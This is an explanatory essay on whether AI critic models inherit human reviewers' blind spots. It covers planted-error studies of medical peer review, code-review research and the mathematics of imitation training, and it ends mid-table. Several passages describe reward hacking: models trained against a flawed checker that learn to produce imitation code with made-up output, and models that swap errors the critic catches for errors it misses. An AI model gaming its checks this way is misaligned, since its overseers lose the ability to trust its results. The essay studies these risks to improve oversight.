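# Whether critic models inherit the blind spots of the human reviewers they imitate

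## Critic models and the blind spots they can inherit

A critic model, or critic, is a language model trained or prompted to point out flaws in work such as a computer program, a summary or a research paper, whether a person or another model produced it. Many critics learn from human reviewers, either by copying critiques that people wrote or by producing critiques that people rate highly. Human reviewers overlook some kinds of error far more often than others, and a critic that learns from them may overlook the same kinds. Such a critic would add little to human review because it would miss the same errors.

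### What a critic does, and why developers want one

A critic takes in a task together with an attempt at it, and puts out a critique: a written comment, or a list of comments, each naming a flaw. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, a critic for code. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if the file lies inside the directory `/safedir`. In simplified form, the answer relied on this check:

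```python
full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise PermissionError
```

The check compares only the opening characters of the path, so a file at `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` passes even though it is in a different directory. In a comment on the `if` line, CriticGPT flagged the comparison as insecure because a user could bypass it with a similarly named directory or a symbolic link (a file that points to another location). It recommended a function that compares whole directory names, or a more robust method. The code runs and looks sensible, so a hurried reader could easily approve it.

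Reviewers now often read hurriedly because models produce more than people can check carefully. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer at the company rose by 200% in a year and that reviewers skimmed many pull requests (proposed code changes). After Anthropic began running an automated reviewer on nearly all pull requests, the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. These figures count comments, not confirmed errors, though engineers marked fewer than 1% of the automated reviewer's findings as incorrect.

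As models improve, their remaining mistakes also become subtler and harder for human raters to spot. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warned that models trained on human judgements may learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors "we systematically fail to notice". *DeepCritic* (2025) accordingly presents critics as a way to achieve scalable oversight, meaning supervision that can keep up with models as they improve.

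People still review code alongside critic models. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. The study also found that human reviewers were shifting their attention to high-level concerns such as design and intent. If reviewers leave the details to a critic model, nobody will be checking for the ones it misses.

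### Three training signals

Developers can train a critic on human-written critiques, on human ratings of critiques, or on checkable outcomes.

In imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning, a critic model receives a piece of work and learns to reproduce, word by word, a critique that a person wrote of it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained critics of summaries this way in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.

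In rating-based reinforcement learning, people score critiques, a separate reward model learns to predict those scores, and the critic learns to write critiques that the reward model scores highly. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes training CriticGPT with this method.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a critic model based on a result that a machine can check, such as whether a program passes its tests after another model revises it using the critique. No person has to notice the flaw during training, but someone or something must supply a test that exposes it.

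### Measuring what a critic catches

Recall is the share of real errors that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that point to real errors. A reviewer who objects to every line will have high recall and poor precision, while one who comments only when certain will have the reverse.

Developers choose a point between these extremes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's code reviewer, which was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025. They wanted each comment to be worth the reader's time, and wrote its value as

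P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The critic's developers accepted somewhat lower recall, reasoning that users stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. A recall figure alone therefore reflects both what the critic can find and how readily its developers wanted it to flag problems.

Measuring recall also requires a full list of the errors in a work, and nobody has one for real work. A list of the errors people have already found leaves out those they tend to miss. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limit in one of their tests, which contained only issues that humans had identified. If the reviewer raised a new issue, they could not tell from the test whether it was right. Testers can avoid this problem by planting known flaws in a work and recording who finds them.

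A random miss is a flaw that one reviewer overlooks but an equally able reviewer may well catch. A blind spot is a type of error that a reviewer, or a whole group of reviewers, misses most of the time. Adding reviewers quickly reduces random misses but helps much less with a shared blind spot. If five people each have an independent 50% chance of catching a flaw, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If each has only a 10% chance, all five will miss it about 59% of the time. A critic model's blind spot is inherited if it comes from the people whose critiques or ratings trained the model.

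### Silence as a training label

A human critique records what the reviewer noticed and thought worth writing down. If it doesn't mention a passage, the reviewer may have checked the passage and found it sound, skimmed it, or seen a flaw and let it pass. Training usually treats everything unmentioned as sound.

Some code review datasets do this openly. In *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2022) gathered code changes from open-source projects and trained a model to predict whether a change needs a comment. They counted every change with a comment as suspect and labelled the others correct. For the related task of writing the comment, they used only changes that had received one, and kept only the earliest comment when a block of changed lines had several. This excluded anything a second reviewer caught on those lines that the first had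 missed.

The standard task is to predict whether reviewers will comment on a change. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025), which surveyed 24 attempts to automate code review, defines the prediction as a score between 0, for a change that reviewers would accept without comments, and 1, for a change that they would comment on. The definition does not include whether the code works, and a lack of comments is weak evidence that it does. Review tools usually list changed files in alphabetical order, and the paper cites a finding that a file's place in that order correlates with the number of comments it receives, probably because reviewers' attention fades during a long review. A file may therefore be labeled "correct" partly because its name starts with a letter late in the alphabet.

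A critic model that writes free text learns to omit the flaws its human reviewers missed because it is trained to reproduce their critiques. *RL4F* (2023) gives the basic form of this imitation objective: maximise the average of log *p*(*c* | *x*, *ŷ*), where *x* is the task, *ŷ* the attempt, *c* the critique that a person wrote, and *p* the probability that the model assigns to that critique. The probabilities of all possible critiques add up to one, so raising the probability of the person's critique leaves less for all the others combined, including one that names the flaw the person missed. If a program contains a crash and a security hole, and the reviewer mentions only the crash, the model learns to reproduce a critique that mentions only the crash.

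Ratings can have the same gap, because a rater who has not noticed the security hole has no reason to mark down a critique that leaves it out.

In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with 200 pull requests whose human reviews yielded 391 comments on real issues. They had six language models propose further comments, and 80 software engineers checked the results. The final list held 1,505 valid comments, about a quarter of them from the original reviews. A critic that reproduced only the human comments would score 100% recall against the original reviews but 26% against the longer list. The first reviewers may have noticed some of the other 1,114 issues and thought them too small to raise, but in a training set built from their reviews, all of these would count as an absence of flaws.

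The comments that reviewers did write also vary in their value as training data. In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) inspected 383 randomly chosen pairs of code change and comment from a widely used dataset. They judged 184 of them, or 48%, unsuitable for teaching a model to give usable feedback. Of these, 98 asked for no change, many of them plain questions, and 61 depended on information outside the code shown. They argue that a model trained on comments of the second kind learns to guess at a review instead of inferring it from the code.

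### Three causes of a miss

Some of a critic's misses may come from the people who supplied its training signal. In the file example, reviewers who consider `startswith` good enough would repeatedly fail to flag such checks. A critic trained on their reviews would learn to ignore those checks too, even if the model could explain the danger before that training.

A critic may also miss an error because the model is too weak or has too little information, regardless of who trained it. Zhang and colleagues recorded what a reviewer would need to see to make each of their 1,505 comments. The changed lines alone were enough for 754, another 518 required the whole file, and 233 required the wider repository. A critic that receives only the changed lines has no sound basis for making those last 233 comments. Trębacz and colleagues found that a model with access to the whole repository and the ability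 to run code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, even though the humans it learned from had not changed.

A critic may also miss an error because it was rare in training, even though human reviewers might have spotted it at once. For example, a critic trained on short scripts will have seen few of the faults that arise when two programs write to the same file, and it can't learn about them from an outcome-based reward if no test triggers them.

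Gaps of this sort are easy to mistake for inability. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same mistake either in a user's message or in a model's own earlier answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. Across 14 models, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's own answer, so the models had the knowledge but did not use it. Tsui traced the failure to fine-tuning data that rarely includes corrections, and further training on 5,306 examples with corrections shrank the gap by 76%. However, these models were continuing their own text, not reviewing someone else's as critics. The effect was much smaller for mistakes the models had made unprompted, since they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of those mistakes even when shown them as if they came from outside. Tsui argues that the lack of corrections in the training data originates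 in human demonstrations.

How a developer should fix a critic depends on why it misses errors. More examples from the same reviewers will not fill a gap that those reviewers share, and new reviewers will not help a critic that lacks access to the relevant file. When a critic and its reviewers miss the same error, that does not prove the critic inherited the blind spot, because some errors are hard for both people and models to find.

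### What gets through

An uneven critic can be worse than its overall recall suggests. Suppose a body of work contains 100 errors, 50 of type A and 50 of type B. The critic catches 90% of the A errors and 10% of the B errors, and the authors fix whatever it catches.

| Error type | Present | Caught | Surviving | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 90% |
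| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

The critic's overall recall is 50%, the same as if it caught half of each type. But type B now makes up nine tenths of the remaining errors, up from half of the original ones. If a person with the same strengths and weaknesses as the critic then checks the corrected work, they will catch about 9 of the remaining 50 errors, while a person with the opposite profile would catch about 41.

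The imbalance grows when developers use the critic to train another model. Suppose that model earns a reward whenever the critic finds no fault. It then loses the reward for nine in ten A errors but only one in ten B errors. Training therefore discourages A errors much more strongly than B errors, and where the model can replace an A error with a B error, doing so earns it more reward on average.

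Experiments with automatic checkers support this, at least on a small scale. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic using a checker with deliberate errors. Random errors mostly just slowed learning, but consistent wrong approvals, the counterpart of a critic's blind spot, did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close to the right one, it was approving almost everything by about the fiftieth training step, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

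Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and likewise concluded that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. The harm depends largely on whether the model in training can cause wrong approvals through its own choices. When it can't, they found that the harm builds slowly or stays bounded. A model that writes code often can, because it can choose whether a program crashes when something goes wrong or ignores the failure and continues with a default value. If the critic reliably flags crashes but seldom flags ignored failures, training will favour code that ignores failures.

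## Measuring what human reviewers miss

Developers need to know how often human reviewers catch each type of error to predict which errors a critic will learn to overlook. This rate can't be calculated from ordinary review records, but medical journals have measured it since the 1990s by planting errors in papers and counting how many reviewers report them. Most of the evidence on code review comes from classifying reviewers' comments, though a few experiments have also planted defects in code.

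### Planted errors at the BMJ

In a planted-error test, every reviewer reads the same text, so the share who report a flaw gives the group's recall for that flaw.

In an early large test of what reviewers miss, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) put eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, had already accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. They wanted to learn whether reviewers do better when they must sign their reports, or when they don't know who wrote the paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of randomised trials by Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), reports that four groups of reviewers each had a different combination of signed or anonymous reports and visible or hidden author names. A fifth group received the paper as an ordinary submission without knowing about the study. On average, reviewers commented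 on about two of the eight weaknesses. Neither signing nor hiding the authors' names changed how many they found.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger experiment at the same journal, in which 607 BMJ reviewers received three test papers, one after another. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a recall of 29% to 33%.

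Reviewers caught some types of error far more often than others. In all three papers, they most often caught biased randomisation, meaning a way of assigning patients to treatments that lets the groups differ from the start. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. Those figures are consistent with about half of all reviewers reporting it in the first paper. If so, they caught the other eight major errors only 26% of the time on average. Schroter and colleagues say reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. Most of the planted major errors were therefore probably blind spots for these reviewers as a group.

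A developer who builds a similar test for a critic should keep errors that a few pilot readers all miss, as long as there is independent proof that they are errors. Dropping them would remove the errors that matter most for detecting inherited blind spots. If only 5% of reviewers can see a certain flaw, there is a 77% chance that five pilot readers will all miss it.

### Why a reviewer stays silent

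A reviewer may notice an error without reporting it. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, an earlier report on the same trial, suggest that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one reviewer described doing this with a BMJ paper that contained eight planted errors. The reviewer called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller critique if the editors wanted one. A tally of planted errors would give this reviewer at most three out of eight, whatever else the reviewer had noticed.

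However, early stopping can't explain most of the misses. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than reviewers who recommended it. Fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection reported the biased randomisation, although the papers were poor enough to warrant rejection.

Reviewers also differ in how many errors they catch. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, reports that the number of major errors reviewers found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of catching each error independently, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4. The wider spread means that some reviewers caught many errors while others caught hardly any. Low recall therefore comes partly from careless or inexperienced reviewers and partly from errors that are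 hard for everyone. Replacing the weakest reviewers would raise recall but do little to catch the hard errors.

The sample probably makes reviewers look better than they are. Fewer than half of the reviewers whom the researchers assessed for the trial took part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who continued, so the figures for the later papers come from reviewers who had done better at the start. Other features of the trial may have lowered the scores, because the reviewers knew the papers were part of a study, worked unpaid and read about ways of organising clinical work, which was outside their specialities.

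### What a day of training changed

Schroter and colleagues also tested whether training would help. After the first paper, they gave one group of reviewers a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial, mailed a second group a self-taught package on the same subjects, and gave a third no training. The second paper followed two or three months later, and the third about six months after that.

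| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 | Major errors found in paper 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found roughly one more of the nine errors than untrained reviewers did. On the third, the trained groups were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and multiple tests. Even at their best, trained reviewers missed nearly two thirds of the major errors. About four in five of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve.

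The training had a clearer effect on verdicts. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Trained reviewers got better at recognising a bad paper but not much better at listing its flaws, and the list is more important to a developer who needs critiques as training data.

In five comparisons reviewed by Bruce and colleagues, training did not improve the quality of review reports. These programmes were all short, and Schroter and colleagues note that earlier observational research had linked longer training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviewing. A developer has better prospects recruiting reviewers with that background than briefing ordinary reviewers for a day.

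### The same error in a different paper

Reviewers may catch an error in one paper and miss the same error in another. Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) prepared two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) recounts that 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one version or the other. Those who read the positive version found fewer errors, were more likely to recommend publication, and rated the methods higher, although the methods were identical.

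The likely explanation is that a welcome result makes people less suspicious. If so, recall for an error type is an average over many settings, and it is much lower in some than in others. A tester who plants errors only in papers with disappointing results will overestimate how often reviewers catch them in papers with welcome ones. Planting the same error in both kinds of paper would show how much the catch rate differs.

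Reviewers may also examine how a study was done more closely than the ideas behind it. A preliminary study for the Peer Review Congress looked at 45 reviewers' work on 12 BMJ articles and scored how well the review process dealt with errors. The median score was 4.5 for errors in the study itself and 2 for errors in its "mental model", meaning the beliefs on which the study rests. With only 12 articles, this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the finding that BMJ reviewers were especially likely to miss errors in a study's context.

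### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be easier or harder to see than those that authors make themselves. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by using a published paper already full of contradictions. That paper described a study of stem cell treatment in 391 patients with heart failure, and it had survived peer review, outside criticism and a statistical re-review by the journal.

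A discrepancy, as they define it, is a pair of statements that cannot both be true. For example, the paper gave 18.1% as a share of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient accounts for 0.5%. It reported a change of −29.3 for a measurement that went from 1546 to 1539, a change of −7. Patients who had died or dropped out of contact appeared elsewhere as having returned for examinations. Confirming such errors takes no expert judgement, so nobody can dismiss a reviewer's failure to spot one as a difference of opinion.

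The researchers approached 343 people in seven countries, and 260 agreed to take part. Half were medical students, and the others included junior doctors, scientists and professors. The researchers gave each person the paper and asked them to look for discrepancies in its tables and figures. They already knew of 37, and the readers found two more, for a total of 39.

The 260 readers had 10,140 chances to catch one of the 39 discrepancies, and they caught 474, or 4.7%. This count was generous, because a reader who pointed out several examples of one type in a table received credit for every discrepancy of that type in the table. Even so, 62% of readers found nothing, although the best found 26. Most readers (82%) missed even the discrepancy that was noticed most often. Nobody noticed that the paper implied that a patient had a negative score on a heart failure symptom scale that has no negative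 values.

Chance alone could hardly produce that last result. If each reader had a 4.7% chance of spotting each discrepancy, the probability that all 260 would miss a particular one would be about four in a million. The probability is just as small if the calculation includes only the 99 readers who found at least one discrepancy and uses their higher success rate. Some of the 39 discrepancies were much harder to see than others, as the paper's grid of readers against discrepancies also shows. Anyone measuring blind spots should record results in such a grid, because a single overall recall figure can't distinguish an error that a few readers catch from one that nobody catches.

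More experience and more time made little difference. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. When asked afterwards what they had done, many readers said they had compared the treatment groups or looked for possible conclusions. Only 30% described checking both main tables for discrepancies, although that was their task. Readers apparently read as they normally would, to find out what the paper says.

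Less notorious papers also contain discrepancies. In a blinded comparison, *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* counted 348 discrepancies in 50 retracted reports and 131 in 50 unretracted ones. At least half of the unretracted reports had none, while others had several.

### Checklists

A checklist might help readers who miss errors because they are reading for something else, by telling them where to look. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested this on 119 manuscripts that medical journals had received and later published. They recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial and gave each one a manuscript, a short online course and a checklist tool. The tool drew on CONSORT, a standard list of what such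 a report should contain, and broke each item into specific questions. The junior researchers also checked whether the study's main outcome matched the one its authors had registered in advance.

Experienced systematic reviewers supplied the correct answers. Chauvin and colleagues then compared the novices with the journals' own reviewers, whose reports they merged, so a problem counted as caught if any one of a journal's reviewers raised it.

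| | Novices with the checklist | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting: caught | 86% | 20% |
| Incomplete reporting: false alarms | 39% | 23% |
| Switched main outcome: caught | 61% | 11% |
| Switched main outcome: false alarms | 23% | 2% |

In this table, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that reviewers flagged. In usual peer review, reviewers complained about 20% of the incomplete items and 23% of the complete ones, so their complaints were almost no help in identifying which items had a serious gap. This may be partly because the systematic reviewers counted an item as incomplete only when the gap would hinder later research, while a journal's reviewer may ask for more detail on other grounds. But a critic trained on these reports could learn little from them about what incomplete reporting looks like.

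Journal reviewers seldom raised switched outcomes, but they also seldom raised them wrongly. To find a switched outcome, a reviewer has to compare the manuscript with the trial's register entry, and most reviewers probably never did. A critic that receives only the manuscript cannot catch the switch either, however good its training data, because the manuscript alone does not reveal it.

The novices' advantage came with more false alarms. It was also on a narrow task that excluded most of what a reviewer has to judge, such as whether the research question makes sense. Chauvin and colleagues therefore propose that junior researchers check the reporting while senior reviewers concentrate on matters that need their expertise.

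Other trials of checklists have been less encouraging. Bruce and colleagues pooled two, both at the journal *Medicina Clínica*, and found no improvement in the final manuscripts. But these trials didn't measure recall, which a checklist can raise without improving the published paper if the authors don't act on what the reviewer says. The reviewers who used the checklists were also statisticians, who may already have known most of what the checklists covered.

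Adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscripts by a little over half a standard deviation, but this estimate comes from two small trials, and the true effect could be much smaller or larger. A statistician looks for errors that a clinician tends to miss, so the journal gains a reviewer with different blind spots. In a chapter revised in January 2026, Boudreau collects the published randomised experiments run inside working peer-review systems and notes how little causal research exists on peer review, despite its influence.

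### How much of reviewing is chance

A second reviewer will catch some of what the first misses. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, have twice measured how much verdicts vary between reviewers. In 2014, they sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees, neither of which knew what the other had decided. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of these papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, at a much larger conference, the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and a second run of the process would again have changed about half of the accepted list.

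Each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers. If both had chosen at random, the second would have rejected about three quarters of the papers the first accepted. The reviewers did better than that, but not by a wide margin. Training a critic on one set of reviews per paper is therefore risky, since a different set could easily have led to the opposite verdict.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in judgment rather than missed errors. Two reviewers may see the same flaw and differ on how much it matters, or one may value novelty more. *Does peer review identify the best papers*, a simulation study of journal publishing, found that chance strongly influenced acceptance under every system it modelled, and traced the effect to reviewers and readers having different standards of quality.

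Agreement also doesn't prove that the reviewers saw everything. If both committees overlook a fatal flaw and accept the paper, the experiment counts the result as consistent. If the organisers had replaced every reviewer with copies of one person, consistency would have been nearly perfect, but the experiment would not have revealed that person's blind spots. Consistency experiments can therefore measure how much reviewers differ, but a developer needs known errors to find out what they all miss.

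### What code reviewers find

Most research on code reviewers' blind spots begins with the comments they leave. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) sorted what professionals and students found in reviews. About three quarters of the findings concerned how easy the code would be to understand and change, and about a quarter concerned what the program does when it runs. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) found a similar three-to-one ratio in the changes developers made during review in two open-source projects.

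In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied teams at Microsoft, where the main reason people gave for reviewing code was to find defects. But when Bacchelli and Bird classified 570 review comments, only about one in seven concerned a defect, and most of those dealt with small, local mistakes in logic.

These figures are shares of the problems reviewers found, not recall, which is the share of existing problems they found, so they don't show that reviewers are blind to functional defects. Suppose a set of changes contains 30 maintainability problems and 10 functional defects, and reviewers catch half of each. They will report 15 and 5, a ratio of three to one. If the code contained 30 functional defects instead, and reviewers still caught only 5, the ratio would be the same, but their recall for functional defects would be 17%. A researcher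 who has only the comments can't tell these two cases apart. The figures do show that a critic trained on review comments will learn from far more remarks about naming and structure than about wrong results.

Separating the two requires planted defects, which a few researchers have used. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of a file's position in the review list. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, files near the top received more comments than later ones, even after the researchers controlled for differences such as the number of added lines. They then asked 106 people to review a change with two unrelated defects in two files, and swapped the order of the files for half of them. Position made no difference to one of the defects, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of reviewers would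 catch that defect in the first file, only about 26% would catch it in the last.

The order in which reviewers read files can create blind spots for certain types of error. In many projects, the tests sit in a folder called `tests`, which comes after the main code in `src` when a review tool sorts files alphabetically. Reviewers then reach the tests when they are most tired, and tend to miss faulty tests more often than other errors. These misses may look random, because a defect's position has nothing to do with how hard it is to understand. A tester can check for the effect of position by planting the same defect in different places.

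Eye-tracking can separate reviewers who never looked at a faulty line from those who looked at it and saw nothing wrong, a difference that written reviews don't record. Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues (2006) tracked the eye movements of five programmers searching short programs for a defect. The programmers tended to read through most of the code once before returning to particular parts, and those who spent less time on this first pass generally took longer to find the defect. Sharif, Falcone and Maletic (2012) repeated the experiment with 15 people and also found that a longer first pass went with faster detection. Both studies used programs small enough for a reviewer to look at every line, which is seldom practical in a change that spans dozens of files. Neither study ranks error types by how often people miss them.

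In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 developers code that failed to check data from outside the program, a fault related to the weak file path check that CriticGPT flagged. Developers were more likely to notice the flaw when the code made a possible attack visible. Many who missed it at first found it once warned that the code contained a vulnerability, so they had the knowledge but had not applied it. Sixty developers (41%) could not find it even after the warning.

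In a follow-up experiment, *Less Is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues asked some of 150 developers to pay attention to security during a review, without saying that anything was wrong. This made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability as developers without the instruction. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in the code.

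A difference between the tasks may explain why this result looks at odds with the success of the checklist for trial reports. The novices could answer most of that checklist's questions by finding a sentence in the manuscript, whereas a developer who reads "check that input is validated" must still work out whether the code does so. The comparison suggests that asking for a specific kind of error helps when a reviewer could recognise it but isn't looking for it. A checklist adds more when it turns a difficult judgement into a simple search. Someone collecting critiques to train a critic can add a one-line instruction about security and, with little effort, obtain examples that ordinary reviews would leave out.

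The experiments above planted only one or two kinds of defect at a time, so none measured human recall across code defects as broadly as the BMJ trials did for errors in medical papers. More recent work has concentrated on automated reviewers. In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 99 papers from 2015 to 2025 and concluded that existing datasets give limited insight into which review skills they test. They call for finer tests that score each kind of task separately. Developers who need recall figures for defects such as race conditions or missing permission checks will probably have to plant those errors and measure recall themselves.

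### What extra reviewers can fix

Ten reviewers can be enough to detect a severe blind spot. Suppose each reviewer catches type A errors 60% of the time and type B errors 5% of the time, and a tester shows one planted error to ten reviewers. If the tester calls the error a blind spot when two or fewer of them report it, the tester will mislabel either type about 1% of the time. Distinguishing a 5% catch rate from a 10% one would take far more reviewers, but a developer seldom needs that precision to decide where a critic needs help.

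The same two rates determine how much adding reviewers to a panel helps. If reviewers work independently, the chance that all *n* of them miss an error is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is each reviewer's recall.

| Reviewers | All miss a type A error | All miss a type B error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 95% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 86% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 60% |

Three reviewers together miss 6.4% of type A errors (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064) but 86% of type B errors. An editor would need 54 reviewers to bring the type B figure down to 6.4%. Reviewers miss type A errors mostly at random, but they share a blind spot for type B errors.

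Real panels may do worse than this calculation suggests, because average recall can hide a blind spot within an error type that looks safe. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of three quarters of the A errors, and the remaining quarter are of a kind that nobody catches. Average recall for type A is still 60%, but three reviewers will now miss 26% of A errors instead of 6.4%, and adding more reviewers can't bring the figure below 25%. A tester can guard against this by dividing errors into narrow types and looking at each planted error separately, as Cole and colleagues did with their 39 discrepancies.

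Changing what one reviewer looks for helps more than adding another reviewer of the same kind. Suppose the editor asks one of the three to search only for B errors, and that reviewer catches 60% of them. The panel then misses 36% of B errors instead of 86%. But with only two people looking for A errors, it misses 16% of those instead of 6.4%.

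## Predicting what imitation will copy

If 60% of reviewers mention one type of error and 5% mention another, a critic trained on their critiques will tend to mention the two types at about those rates. How developers sample from the critic can raise or lower the rates, and knowledge from earlier training can partly override them.

### Why imitation produces an average reviewer

In imitation training, a model does well when it gives high probability to whatever the person wrote. Suppose a share *p* of reviewers mention a certain flaw, and the model mentions it with probability *q*. The model's average loss on that choice is

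−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. If 5% of reviewers mention a missing permission check, a model that mentioned it every time would be right about the code and would still do badly in training, because 95% of the critiques it had to predict leave the check out.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out what this means for a model with several teachers. They assume *k* experts who are equally likely to label any given input, and a model with unlimited data that can fit any pattern. That model learns the mixture

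f̄(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σ fᵢ(*y* | *x*),

where fᵢ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that expert *i* gives output *y* for input *x*. Each output earns a reward that measures its quality. Proposition 1 of the paper states that at least one expert always does as well as the model or better. The reason is simple: the model's average reward is the mean of the experts' average rewards, and a mean can't exceed the largest number in it.

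For a critic, the reward could be the share of real errors that a critique names. If five reviewers catch 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of errors, a perfect imitator of the group catches 30%. If one of the five always reports missing permission checks and the others never do, the imitator will report them 20% of the time.

Real training data also gives more weight to reviewers who write more. If one reviewer wrote half the critiques and never mentions permission checks, the critic will mention them at most half the time, however careful the other reviewers are.

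### How a model can beat its teachers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how closely its output follows those probabilities. At temperature 1, a word with a 5% probability appears 5% of the time. Lower temperatures favour the more likely words, and near 0 the model almost always picks the most likely one.

Sampling at low temperature can avoid the limit in Proposition 1. By Proposition 2, sampling beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most probable output does. Choosing the most probable output of a mixture is like taking a vote among the experts. The right answer wins when the experts make different mistakes, because their wrong answers split the vote, but a mistake that most of them share will win instead.

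Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the next move in games from Lichess, an online chess server. Each model learned only from the written moves and results of games by players below a certain rating, without the board or the ratings. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels of strength.

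At a temperature of 0.001, the models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither outplayed the players it learned from. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them at any temperature.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. A weak player makes many reasonable moves and an occasional blunder, and a vote among players removes the blunders that the others would not have made.

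The researchers suspect that the third model failed because its teachers were too alike. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. There is some support for this explanation, since players' moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose. But that measure covers only positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, and there were only three models to compare, so the explanation is less certain than the effect. If the explanation is right, low temperature removed the chess equivalent of random misses but left the shared blind spots.

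### What low temperature does to a critique

A critique differs from a chess move because a reviewer can simply leave something out. Suppose that mentioning a certain flaw is a yes-or-no choice with probability *p*. Language models usually apply temperature by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling, so at temperature *T* the critic mentions the flaw with probability

*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)).

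The proof in *Transcendence* uses a slightly different formula, but with both formulas the probability of choosing the most probable output approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0. The table shows the result for three error types, along with the chance that a flaw appears in at least one of several critiques written at temperature 1.

| Mention rate among reviewers, and at *T* = 1 | One critique, *T* = 0.5 | One critique, *T* near 0 | 8 critiques, *T* = 1 | 20 critiques, *T* = 1 |
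|---|---|---|---|---|
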